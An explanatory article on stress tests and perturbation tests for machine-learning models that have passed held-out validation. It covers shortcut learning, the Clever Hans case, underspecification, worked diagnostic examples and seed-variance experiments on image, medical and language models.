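# Stress Tests and Perturbation Tests for Models That Have Passed Validation

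## Held-out validation, shortcuts and the idea of a stress test

In machine learning, a stress test scores a trained model on inputs chosen or built to check a required behaviour that ordinary validation does not check. A perturbation test is a stress test that alters inputs and compares the model's outputs before and after the change. Developers run these tests on models that have already passed validation, because a model can pass by learning some incidental feature of the data that accompanies the right answer, instead of learning the task. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) write in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that stress tests are becoming part of the standards of evidence in medicine, economics, public policy and epidemiology.

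### Training and held-out validation

Most work on stress tests concerns supervised learning, where developers start with examples whose right answers they already know, such as photographs of skin paired with diagnoses. They want a function that takes an input x and returns the right answer, or label, y. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers on the examples are mostly right. A predictor is a trained model viewed as such a function. A pipeline, in the wording of the 2022 journal version of the same paper, is the full procedure that trains and validates a predictor. One pipeline can produce many different predictors.

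A predictor could do well on its training examples by memorising them. To catch this, developers split the data at random before training, train on one part and hold back the rest for scoring. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this split assumes the same process generated both parts and the same sampling procedure picked them. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or iid. "Independent" means that drawing one example doesn't affect the next draw, and "identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same source. Scoring a predictor on held-out examples of this kind is called iid evaluation, or held-out validation.

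In symbols, let P be the distribution that the data come from, f the predictor, and ℓ a loss that equals 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. What developers would like to know is the expected loss on new data, or risk:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) drawn from P.

The average loss over the held-out examples is a good estimate of R(f). If a predictor gets 900 of 1,000 held-out examples right, its accuracy on further data from P is about 90%, give or take two percentage points.

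This guarantee is real, but it covers only average performance on P. Accuracy of 90% overall is compatible with 50% on a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the data. The guarantee also does not extend to a clinic with a different camera or different patients, because data from that clinic do not come from P. Nor does it establish which features of the input the predictor used.

### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

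Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the last of these gaps with a toy example. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing on pictures that broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned where the objects were and ignored what they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original pictures, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A held-out set from the same source cannot distinguish a rule about shape from a rule about position or size.

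The link between position and label in those pictures is a spurious correlation, an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in every setting where the model must work. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a predictor uses to reach its answers. Data can contain spurious correlations that a given predictor doesn't use. For example, Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same operations everywhere in a picture, could not have used position as a shortcut.

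A medical case shows the same thing with more at stake. Doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with violet surgical ink, so clinical photographs may show ink around melanomas (a dangerous skin cancer) more often than around harmless moles. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, examined a neural network that had been trained on more than 120,000 images and was already approved as a medical device in the European market. They photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They made a third set by cropping the pictures down to the lesion, which removed the ink.

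Winkler and colleagues found that the network correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles when the skin was unmarked, but 45.8% of the same moles when there was ink on the skin. False alarms rose from 17 to 58 out of 107. In the cropped pictures, it cleared 97.2%, with three false alarms. The network caught 22 of the 23 melanomas in the unmarked pictures and all 23 in both the inked and cropped sets, so the ink pushed its answers towards cancer for both benign moles and melanomas.

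Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been common in the melanoma pictures of the training data. The cropped pictures beat the bare ones, which had no ink to remove, so the surrounding skin or the tighter framing must also have mattered. Still, the difference in results between bare and inked photographs of the same mole is hard to explain unless the ink had an effect.

D'Amour and colleagues also point out that a doctor who uses the marker may know things that the photograph does not show. In that case, the ink carries extra information about the diagnosis, and a predictor with the best possible held-out score has to use it. But in the clinic, the network is meant to help with the judgement the doctor makes before marking the skin, when there is no ink in the photograph.

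The effect is often named after Clever Hans, a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions about arithmetic, calendars and music by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions one at a time. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst reports that the horse got 90 to 100% of answers right when the questioner knew the answer, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. Pfungst next fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials where he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 where he certainly could not.

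Questioners leaned forward slightly after posing a problem. When the taps reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and this was Hans's cue to stop. He gave wrong answers when people suppressed the movement, and people who made it on purpose could control his tapping.

Asking Hans more of the usual questions would never have exposed this, because the same jerk of the head came with every new question. Held-out data have the same weakness. Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so accuracy stays high throughout model selection. Animal researchers learned this lesson early. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?*, a study of how dogs respond to pointing, recalls that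 experimenters usually know the right answer and that some built special apparatus to minimize their contact with the animal.

Pfungst's records also show that a subject can depend completely on a cue and still pass a test that only partly removes it. His earlier trials used smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could be sure whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as blind trials, which made Hans appear to be right about half the time without seeing anybody.

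Work on this problem has grown up under a confusing number of names. Delzer and Bender list shortcut learning, the Clever Hans effect, simplicity bias, distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation, and they complain that researchers mostly cite their own community. Geirhos and colleagues add older terms from machine learning, among them dataset bias and covariate shift, and note that psychologists speak of unintended cue learning. The names overlap without being synonyms:

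- Simplicity bias is a proposed cause, the tendency of neural networks to prefer features that are easy to fit.
- The Clever Hans effect is the outcome, good answers that rest on the wrong signal.
- Group robustness is a goal, good performance in every subgroup including the small ones. Distributionally robust optimisation pursues it by training against the worst-case loss instead of the average.
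- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs between training and use, which is often the moment when a shortcut stops working.

### Contracts, and tests that can break them

Before anyone can test for a shortcut, somebody has to write down what the predictor should do. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in an AI system as trust that a particular contract will hold, and they insist that the contract be explicit. D'Amour and colleagues build on this idea. The contract may concern accuracy, fairness, privacy or anything else people need from the system, and it always applies to a particular context. For example, a medical classifier may fulfill its contract on samples like those it was trained on but not on others.

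For D'Amour and colleagues, a contract is an explicit statement of how a predictor should behave, which a test can falsify. Held-out validation tests one contract, about average performance on future data from the training distribution. Stress tests cover other contracts. One is "Ink on the surrounding skin does not change the diagnosis", which the experiment with the violet marker falsified. Another is "Hans answers correctly when nobody in sight knows the answer", which was also falsified.

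Jacovi and colleagues name several assumptions that must hold for a test result to justify trust in a contract. The labels must be right, the examples must be representative for that contract, and the world must not have changed much since the examples were collected. A good score on the metric must also imply that the model can keep the contract. This last requirement is often the hardest to meet. Fairness, for instance, has several formal measures, such as demographic parity and equal error rates across groups. Each captures a different aspect of what people mean by the word, and no system can satisfy all of them. The contract about ink is much easier to test, since one can apply ink and count the diagnoses that change. Even then, one clear failure refutes the contract, while a pass supports it only for the kinds of input that were tried.

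D'Amour and colleagues sort stress tests into three types. A stratified evaluation divides a standard test set by some feature, such as skin type, and compares the scores across the parts. A shifted evaluation scores the predictor on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. A contrastive evaluation modifies individual inputs and checks whether the outputs change in ways they should not. One can add a fourth type, the ablation test, which removes part of the input to see whether the predictor needed it.

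Only some of these are perturbation tests. Contrastive evaluations and ablation tests always qualify because they alter inputs, while stratified evaluations only regroup existing examples. A shifted evaluation is a perturbation test if the tester adds noise to existing photographs and compares the results, but not if the tester takes new photographs with another camera. Drawing ink beside a mole was a contrastive change, and both cropping the picture and Pfungst's use of blinders were ablations.

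### Adversarial attacks, bank stress tests and retraining

An adversarial attack also alters inputs, but the attacker searches for the change that does the most damage to one particular model, often a pattern in the pixels too faint for a person to notice. The designer of a stress test starts from the task and picks a change because it is likely to occur or because it isolates a suspected shortcut. Ink on skin, for example, is a suitable change even if another would damage the model more. The two approaches can overlap, since resistance to attack can itself be a contract, and Jacovi and colleagues list it among the things a specialised test set can check.

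Financial regulators use the term "stress test" for a calculation of whether a bank's capital would survive a severe scenario such as a deep recession. A machine-learning stress test need not involve extreme conditions. Inked moles, for example, are common in dermatology clinics, and a tester uses them to learn what the predictor responds to rather than how it performs under extreme conditions.

"Perturbation" also has two senses, which are easier to confuse because both occur in the same paper. D'Amour and colleagues perturb the training run by changing an arbitrary detail, such as the random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of training). They then retrain the model and compare the resulting predictors to detect underspecification, which means that the pipeline could return many predictors with equal held-out scores but different behaviour elsewhere. This procedure needs several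 predictors and leaves every input unchanged, whereas a perturbation test needs only one predictor and two versions of the same input.

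## Why a held-out test cannot reveal a shortcut

A held-out score estimates only the risk R(f), which is an average over the training distribution P and is written R_P(f) from here on. With n held-out examples, the score typically differs from R_P(f) by about √(R_P(f)(1 − R_P(f))/n). The expected score depends only on how often f is wrong on inputs from P, so two predictors that are wrong equally often on those inputs have the same expected score, whatever features they use and however they would behave on other data.

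D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of predictors that a pipeline could return with near-optimal risk on P. To make this exact, one can fix a small tolerance ε and include f in F* if R_P(f) is within ε of the minimum. The model with the best validation score is normally in F*, but its score gives almost no reason to prefer it to the other members, since their risks differ by at most ε. A very large test set could detect that difference, but it would still be a difference in performance on P. Someone who wants to use the predictor on data from another distribution Q needs a low R_Q(f), and R_Q can vary widely within F*.

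### A worked example

Suppose a predictor has to tell from a scan whether a patient has a disease, and half the patients have it. The true sign of the disease is a shadow on the scan, which appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Some scans also have a tag printed in the corner, which shows only that a particular machine took them. The tag is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the hospital that supplied the training data scans most of its sick patients on that machine.

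**Case A: the tag is more reliable than the shadow.** Let the tag agree with the diagnosis 95% of the time, and let tag and shadow be independent given the diagnosis, so that their log-odds add. The odds that the shadow is right are 9 to 1, which is 2.20 in natural log-odds. For the tag they are 19 to 1, or 2.94. The tag therefore outweighs the shadow whenever the two conflict, and the best possible predictor on P always gives the answer the tag indicates.

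Among 1,000 patients, we expect the tag and the shadow to both be right in 855 cases and both be wrong in 5. Only the tag is right in 95 cases, and only the shadow is right in 45. A predictor that follows the tag therefore scores 95%, and one that follows the shadow scores 90%. At a hospital where the tag appears at random, the tag predictor's score falls to 50%, while the shadow predictor's stays at 90%.

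A shortcut can do harm even when it is weaker than the true sign. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a model with one core feature and any number of shortcuts, all independent given the label, and shows that the log-odds of the shortcuts add. Two tags that each agree with the diagnosis 80% of the time have log-odds of 1.39 each, or 2.77 together, which is enough to override the shadow when both disagree with it. The best predictor on P would then score about 93% on P, but 70% once both tags were random.

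**Case B.** Suppose the tag appears on exactly those scans that show the shadow, in every training and test example. The predictor that follows the tag and the predictor that follows the shadow then give the same answer for every patient, so both score 90%. In the hospital with random tags, the tag predictor scores 50% and the shadow predictor scores 90%, as before.

| Predictor | Held-out accuracy | Accuracy with random tags | Answers that change when only the tag changes |
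|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, follows the tag | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Case A, follows the shadow | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Case B, follows the tag | 90% | 50% | 100% |
| Case B, follows the shadow | 90% | 90% | 0% |

A larger test set does not reveal the shortcut. Going from 1,000 held-out patients to a million shrinks the margin of error around a score of 90% from about two percentage points to 0.06, but the score still estimates accuracy only at the first hospital. When the tag duplicates the shadow, the two predictors get identical scores on a test set of any size. When the tag is more reliable than the shadow, extra data make the developer more confident that the tag-following predictor is better, which is true for P but false for the hospital with random tags.

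*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), which compares errors in psychology and machine learning, describes a "big data paradox" in which researchers who overlook non-random sampling become more overconfident as their samples grow. It also criticises the related belief in machine learning that high accuracy on a huge dataset means researchers need not ask how the data arose. Adding training data has the same limitation as adding test data. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a regression used a spurious feature whose relation to the outcome later reversed. Its squared error after the reversal was about 18 times its training error, and larger samples did not reduce this ratio.

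A tester can tell the two predictors apart by adding or removing the tag on a scan and leaving the shadow as it is. Only the predictor that relies on the tag will change its answer. In this idealised example, one scan is enough, even if the tester doesn't know the patient's diagnosis. But the tester must know, from a source outside the dataset, that the tag should make no difference. In case B, the edited scan also shows a combination that P never produces (a shadow without a tag, or a tag without a shadow), so no number of ordinary held-out scans could replace it.

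### Structural failure and underspecification

Cases A and B match D'Amour and colleagues' distinction between structural failure and underspecification. In a structural failure, such as case A, the predictor that relies on the right feature cannot have the best held-out score. They classify the dermatology network's reliance on surgical ink as a structural failure. In an underspecified problem, such as case B, F* contains a predictor with the right basis and others with the wrong one, and the pipeline cannot tell them apart.

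Dropping the tag in case A lowers held-out accuracy by five points, so a developer who looks only at validation scores would have no reason to drop it. In case B, dropping the tag does not lower held-out accuracy. The two kinds of failure should also look different over repeated training runs. If the conflict is structural, D'Amour and colleagues expect identically trained predictors to share the same defect. If the problem is underspecified, the defect can vary from run to run, as they found when they retrained deep networks with small changes.

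Some formal definitions of a shortcut cover only the structural kind. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a feature as spurious if, during training but not deployment, it carries information about the label that the core feature doesn't. This definition covers the tag in case A but not the tag in case B, which adds no information about the label beyond the shadow's, even in training. A predictor that relies on the tag in case B still fails just as badly.

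Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call stable features fully informative if they contain all the information the input has about the label, and partially informative otherwise. The shadow is partially informative in case A and fully informative in case B. Ahuja and colleagues think most human-labelled datasets have fully informative features, since a person who labels a handwritten digit looks at its shape and ignores its colour. If they are right, a conflict like the one in case A is less common in such datasets than the difficulty in case B.

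Polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait from many genetic variants, provide a real example close to case B. Some variants occur together so regularly that researchers keep only one from each correlated cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye from UK Biobank data, varying which variant represented each cluster. The scores performed about equally well on held-out people from the mostly British training population. Their performance varied far more on a "non-British" group, and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. The standard rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choice on British data and no better on the other group.

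Training on an underspecified problem can consistently favour a shortcut rather than pick a solution at random. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a small network trained on examples whose label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input agrees with the label in all but a small share of examples. They prove that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, learns the third input first and that this suppresses learning of the real rule. As the number of inputs grows and the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero, the network becomes almost always right on the majority and almost always wrong on the exceptions. This happens even with enough examples to learn the rule if the shortcut were absent. They also have preliminary evidence that if the share of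 exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the rule too, without forgetting the shortcut.

Retraining a model can therefore produce the same bad result every time. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits classifiers trained on a widely used collection of fake news. Over five random seeds, a small language model reached a validation score of 0.9999 on F1, which combines precision and recall. On topics absent from its training data, it averaged 0.26, with little variation between seeds. The audit attributes the drop to traces of where each article came from. Part of the drop was due to the classifier's cut-off, since one chosen with hindsight raised the score to 0.80. Neither problem showed up in the validation score.

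### An epidemic and a random network

Underspecification does not require a spurious feature, or even a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Its equations are

dS/dt = −βSI/N, dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D, dR/dt = I/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the average time that a person stays infectious. They generated data from exactly this model, so the only task was to recover β and D from the early case counts and forecast the rest.

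At the start almost everybody is susceptible, so S is close to N and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early counts determine only that difference. For example, infections grow at 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and when β = 1.2 and D = 1 day.

The later course of each epidemic depends on βD, the number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. It is 3 for the first disease and 1.2 for the second. In the SIR model, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), or about 30% for the first disease and 1.5% for the second. In a city of a million, about 300,000 people would be ill at once with the first disease and about 15,000 with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

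The forecast depends on the value of D at which the fitting procedure happens to start. Holding back some of the early days for validation would not help, because both parameter pairs fit those days too. Epidemiologists get around the problem with outside information, using studies of patients to learn about D and surveys of who meets whom to learn about β. Unlike in case B, waiting would also help, because the curves separate as the number of susceptible people falls, but by then the forecast is much less useful.

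The other theoretical example in their paper is closer to modern machine learning. A random-feature model is a network with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights W are drawn at random. Training adjusts only the second-layer weights, θ, and the prediction is f_W(x) = θᵀσ(Wx), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. When there are more hidden units than training examples, many choices of θ fit the training data perfectly, and training selects the one with the smallest norm.

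D'Amour and colleagues analyse the limit in which the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units all grow in proportion. In this limit, two independent draws of W give predictors with indistinguishable risk on P, although the functions are nearly as different as that shared risk allows. For any draw W₀, some small constant shift of the inputs roughly triples the risk of its predictor but hardly affects a predictor built from another draw.

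The analysts chose this shift as a worst case using their knowledge of W₀, so the result is not evidence that such shifts arise in clinics or from cameras. It does prove that models with equal held-out risk can have very different risks on a nearby distribution. It also shows that the direction in which a model is weak can depend on random numbers drawn before training, so a tester cannot work out that direction from the task alone.

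### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Long before deep learning, statisticians noticed that many models can fit the same data equally well. They call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) gives a typical definition of the Rashomon set as every model in a given class whose test-set error is within ε of a reference model's. F* is essentially the same idea, defined using true risk instead of measured error.

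One consequence is predictive multiplicity, in which models in the Rashomon set give different answers for the same individual. Two predictors that are each 90% accurate can disagree about as many as 20% of people, if their mistakes never coincide. When they disagree about someone whose loan or parole depends on the answer, the choice of model decides the outcome. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that the disagreement is largest near decision boundaries and disproportionately affects minority groups.

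*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that enumerating the whole set of models is generally intractable. A small sample may be enough, however. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a few models gave nearly the same estimates of disagreement as an enumeration of about two million, if the few varied in both training data and parameters.

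Measuring disagreement on held-out people is useful and requires no labels, but it would miss case B because the predictor that follows the tag and the one that follows the shadow agree on everyone at the first hospital. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) argues for a wider notion of multiplicity that includes any difference in behaviour across the Rashomon set that has real-world consequences, not only conflicting predictions. Underspecification, as D'Amour and colleagues use the term, fits this wider notion because the differences that concern them may appear only on inputs outside P.

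### Whether one distribution can ever identify a shortcut

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no analysis of the same data, however clever, can distinguish stable features from spurious ones without further assumptions. They treat the direct causes of the label as the stable features. They show that for any joint distribution of inputs and labels in which some spurious feature is related to the label, another causal model with different stable features produces exactly the same distribution.

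Their example has two binary features and data pooled from two sources. The first feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and the second 85%, independently given the label. The first feature may agree 75% of the time in both sources, while the second agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Or the second may agree 85% of the time in both, while the first agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The pooled data are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows which source each data point came from can find out which feature varies.

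Lin and colleagues tested this on two datasets of coloured handwritten digits, one in which shape was the stable feature and one in which colour was. EIIL, a method that tries to infer the sources, scored 67.2% after a shift when shape was stable and 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true sources, scored 66.4% and 84.7% on the same two datasets. EIIL evidently succeeded on the first dataset because its built-in assumptions happened to fit that dataset.

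Work from 2025 and 2026 has not overturned this result and is mostly about what extra information would be enough. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) concludes that one can reject a feature learned in a single environment only with evidence from another. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a linear model with Gaussian noise that if the spurious relation is the same in every environment, no sample is large enough to identify the stable part. A few environments that differ a lot can be more useful than many similar ones. The paper also shows, under an unproved assumption about computational hardness, that even when the data determine the stable part, there are problems in which an exhaustive search would find it but no efficient algorithm can.

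Edits to inputs can also provide information that a held-out test lacks, because each edit that leaves the right answer unchanged creates a situation that the original data did not contain. Alavi derives an upper bound on a model's error under a family of shifts from the model's held-out error, how often its answers change under the edits, and an audit of how often the edits make the label wrong. The bound does not cover shortcuts based on features that none of the edits change.

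### When held-out validation is enough

Held-out validation is enough if the predictor will be used on data from P and the people who rely on it care only about average performance. In case A, a predictor that uses the tag is the better choice as long as it stays in the first hospital and that hospital's practices don't change.

Validation can also carry over to some changed settings. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes one such case, in which the relation between the complete input and the label is the same in every environment, and every environment covers the whole range of possible inputs. The best predictor on P has then learned the right answer for each input, so it remains the best when the mix of inputs changes.

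The marker example violates these conditions in two ways. When the tag is more reliable, the relation changes. A patient with a shadow and no tag has a 32% chance of disease at the first hospital and a 90% chance at the hospital with random tags. When the tag duplicates the shadow, the relation stays the same for every scan the first hospital produces, but that hospital never produces a scan with a shadow and no tag.

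Validation is also better able to detect a shortcut when the true sign is perfectly reliable and the marker isn't. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) studies this situation. If the shadow were always right and the tag right 95% of the time, the two would conflict on about 50 patients in a held-out set of 1,000. A predictor that followed the shadow would score 100%, and one that followed the tag would score 95%. However, the test set must contain enough conflicts to show the difference. If the tag were wrong for one patient in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing no conflicts.

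A held-out test may miss a shortcut even if the spurious and stable features disagree in many of its examples, as a small example from Ahuja and colleagues shows. The label equals a stable feature that is 0 or 1, and a spurious feature, also 0 or 1, often matches it. A linear classifier that gives the stable feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of 0.1 classifies every combination of the two correctly, so its held-out score is perfect. If the spurious feature later reaches a value of 10, say because somebody recalibrates an instrument, the classifier gets every example with a stable feature of 0 wrong. Developers sometimes rely on a looser empirical regularity, that held-out accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data, which none of these conditions guarantees.

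## Retraining one pipeline many times to see what validation leaves open

To check whether held-out accuracy is enough to tell how a predictor will behave on other data, developers can train the same pipeline several times, changing only a detail that should make no difference, and see whether the resulting predictors agree on a stress test. In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues did this with image classifiers, medical models, language models and genetic risk scores. In a short summary of the work, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) write that the small changes caused substantial variation in every field tested. The evidence is stronger in some fields than in others.

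### The protocol

The detail they changed was usually the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples. Nobody picks a seed for what it implies about skin lesions or grammar. If a behaviour changes with the seed, then neither the training data nor the developer's decisions fixed that behaviour. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train the pipeline K times on the same data with the same settings, using a new seed each time.
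2. Score all K predictors on the ordinary held-out set and confirm that the scores are practically equal. If they are not, validation can already tell the predictors apart, and a developer would simply keep the best one.
3. Run the same stress tests on every predictor.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test scores with the spread of the held-out scores.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation across the K predictors, √(Σ(aₖ − ā)²/(K − 1)), where aₖ is the score of predictor k and ā is the average score. D'Amour and colleagues also ask whether held-out scores predict stress-test scores. If the predictors with the best held-out scores also did best on the stress test, ordinary model selection would find them and the spread would do little harm. They also ask whether the differences are systematic, meaning that the predictors respond to different things in the input rather than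 just making scattered errors on different examples.

They call this method conservative because a new seed reaches only some of the predictors in F*, the set that a pipeline could return with near-optimal held-out risk. Other arbitrary choices might reach predictors whose behaviour differs more. A wide spread is therefore good evidence that validation did not determine a behaviour, but a narrow spread is poor evidence that the behaviour is sound, because all K predictors may share one shortcut. The fake-news classifiers in the previous section failed on new topics with little variation between seeds, so a developer who looked only at the spread would have missed the problem.

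### Fifty image classifiers

The clearest results came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 categories. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, taken from the ImageNet-C set of artificially corrupted images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 22 times as large.

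Chance errors on separate images cannot explain this. Suppose that each image had its own fixed probability of being classified correctly, and that its result were drawn independently for each new seed. Over n images, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds would then be at most 0.5/√n, or 0.22 percentage points for the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The spread on ordinary photographs is below this limit, but the spread on pixelated ones is more than ten times the limit. Some seeds must have produced networks that handle pixelation better across many images at once.

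D'Amour and Heller report that accuracy on corrupted images varied in a similar way in a second group of classifiers, which used a larger model and much more training data. These classifiers all started from one network trained on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million images. Their seeds differed only during fine-tuning, the shorter second stage in which developers adapt an existing network to a particular task.

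### Medical predictors and the permutation test

The ceiling of 0.5/√n rises quickly as test sets shrink. For a subgroup of 500 patients it is 2.2 points, so a spread that would be remarkable on ImageNet could be entirely noise in the medical experiments.

In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The stress test used photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. On these photographs, the networks' performance varied more than their ordinary validation scores suggested. A clinic using that type of camera could therefore get a better or worse model depending on the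 random seed used in training.

The other experiment measured how accurately networks recognised skin conditions in patients with different estimated skin types. Overall accuracy was stable from seed to seed, but accuracy within skin types varied more. Some skin types had few photographs, though, so the extra variation might have come from small samples.

D'Amour and colleagues used a permutation test to separate these explanations. In such a test, the tester computes the spread of the predictors' scores in the real subgroup, then shuffles the labels that mark which photographs belong to the subgroup, keeping its size the same, and computes the spread again. Repeating the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times shows how much the predictors would differ on an arbitrary subgroup of that size. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a spread at least as large as the real one. If 300 of the 1,000 random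 subgroups show at least as much spread as the real subgroup, the p-value is 0.3, and the real subgroup needs no special explanation.

Most of the spread across skin types was consistent with noise. The skin result is considerably weaker than the one for cameras, though D'Amour and Heller present the two as similar. The seed could still affect particular skin types, since a test on a small group will often miss a real difference. A larger collection of photographs of the less common skin types would do more to resolve this than additional seeds would.

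D'Amour and colleagues also retrained models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. These records contain physiological signals, such as the result of a blood test, and operational ones, such as when a doctor ordered it. Operational signals can predict illness because doctors order tests when they are worried, but these signals also depend on each hospital's routines. The seed partly determined how much a model relied on each kind of signal.

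The 1,000 genetic risk scores from the previous section fit the same pattern, although they differed in which genetic variants they used. Knowing which score was best for the British group was almost no help in choosing one for the non-British group.

### One hundred language predictors

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. Its developers pretrain it on a large body of text, and other people fine-tune it for their own tasks. Both stages involve randomness, so D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave them 100 predictors for a task.

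In one task, the predictor rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The stress test measured whether a predictor rated a sentence about an occupation as closer to a sentence about a man or to the same sentence about a woman, and how strongly this lean correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation. A predictor that ignored gender would show no correlation. Among the 100 predictors, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Squared, these figures mean that the employment statistics account for about 9% to 49% of the variation in a predictor's lean. A company that fine-tuned BERT once could have got a predictor from either end of this range without knowing it.

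Each of the five pretraining runs had 20 fine-tunings, which made it possible to test whether the difference arose only in fine-tuning. The pretraining seed affected how much the finished predictors relied on gender, so the five groups of 20 did not look alike, as they would have if fine-tuning were the only source. Anyone who downloads a single pretrained model therefore gets any tendencies that came from its seed.

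D'Amour and colleagues also trained predictors to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and ran several stress tests on each. Scores on different stress tests were only weakly correlated. The image classifiers behaved similarly. D'Amour and Heller follow one arbitrarily chosen classifier through four kinds of corruption and show that its rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the others. There seems to be no general robustness that a lucky seed gives a model and that a single stress test could measure. A developer who cares about motion blur therefore has to test for it, even if the model did well on pixelation.

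These low correlations come from models that perform almost identically on held-out data. The 50 ResNets differed by only tenths of a point, and differences that small are mostly luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Jordan, in which seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on average on a second set (the correlation was 3.1%). Models with much higher held-out accuracy still tend to do better on shifted data, so a developer can use held-out accuracy to choose between a weak architecture and a strong one, but not to choose among 50 training runs of the strong one.

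### Similar spread on ten real-world shifts

The largest piece of contrary evidence comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), which assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as tissue slides from a new hospital in which models had to find tumours, or photographs from new camera traps in which they had to identify animals. Average performance fell on every dataset. But when Koh and colleagues trained each model at least three times, results did not vary much more between runs on shifted data than on familiar data, with average standard deviations of 2.6% and 2.0%.

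These averages leave out two datasets, one of online comments and one of product reviews. On the comments, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for the worst-scoring demographic group. Koh and colleagues excluded both datasets because shifted performance is measured on a smaller subpopulation, which naturally makes the scores more variable. Their caution is fair, but underspecification could also produce a difference this large, and a permutation test would be the way to tell the two explanations apart.

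Results on familiar data also vary widely between runs in *WILDS*. A standard deviation of 2.0 is nearly 20 times the figure for the ImageNet classifiers. On the tumour slides, the standard deviation was 5.2 points for familiar hospitals and 6.4 for the new one. Runs that differ this much on familiar data fail the second step of the protocol, and similar spreads on both kinds of data may mean only that training was unstable everywhere.

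Koh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their benchmark leaves less open. Every dataset supplies training data from several domains, such as hospitals, so a cue that works in only one is less useful to the model. They also choose among models using a validation set that is shifted from the training data, though in a different way from the final test set. If this kept the spread down, underspecification depends on what a developer puts into the pipeline, and adding data from a second hospital might help more than using a bigger network.

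### Seed variance in newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that the effect persists in much larger models, but unevenly. Most of these studies measure benchmark scores over a few seeds and do not run the full protocol.

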